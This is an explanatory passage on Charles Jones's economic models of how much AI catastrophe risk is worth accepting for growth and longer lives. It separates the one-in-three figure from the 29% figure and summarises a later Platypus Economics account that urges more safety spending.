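The one-in-three figure also excludes any benefit from longer lives, because it comes from Jones's simpler model, where AI only makes people richer. It happens to be close to the 29% risk that a planner with γ = 2 would accept for growth and a halved death rate, so it is easy to mistake for the mortality result. But the two figures come from different models and make different assumptions about the value of money. Rejecting log utility is therefore a good objection to the 33% figure but does little to weaken the 29%.

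Platypus Economics published a fuller account in September 2026. Its author calls Jones a friend and discloses Jones's move to Anthropic, which came after both of the papers discussed, on the dilemma and on safety spending. The account ties the one-in-three bet to log utility and treats medical advances separately. It has people becoming 45 times richer in 40 years instead of 55 because the author compounds the 10% growth once a year, while Jones compounds it continuously. The author concludes that society should spend a lot more on AI safety than it does now.
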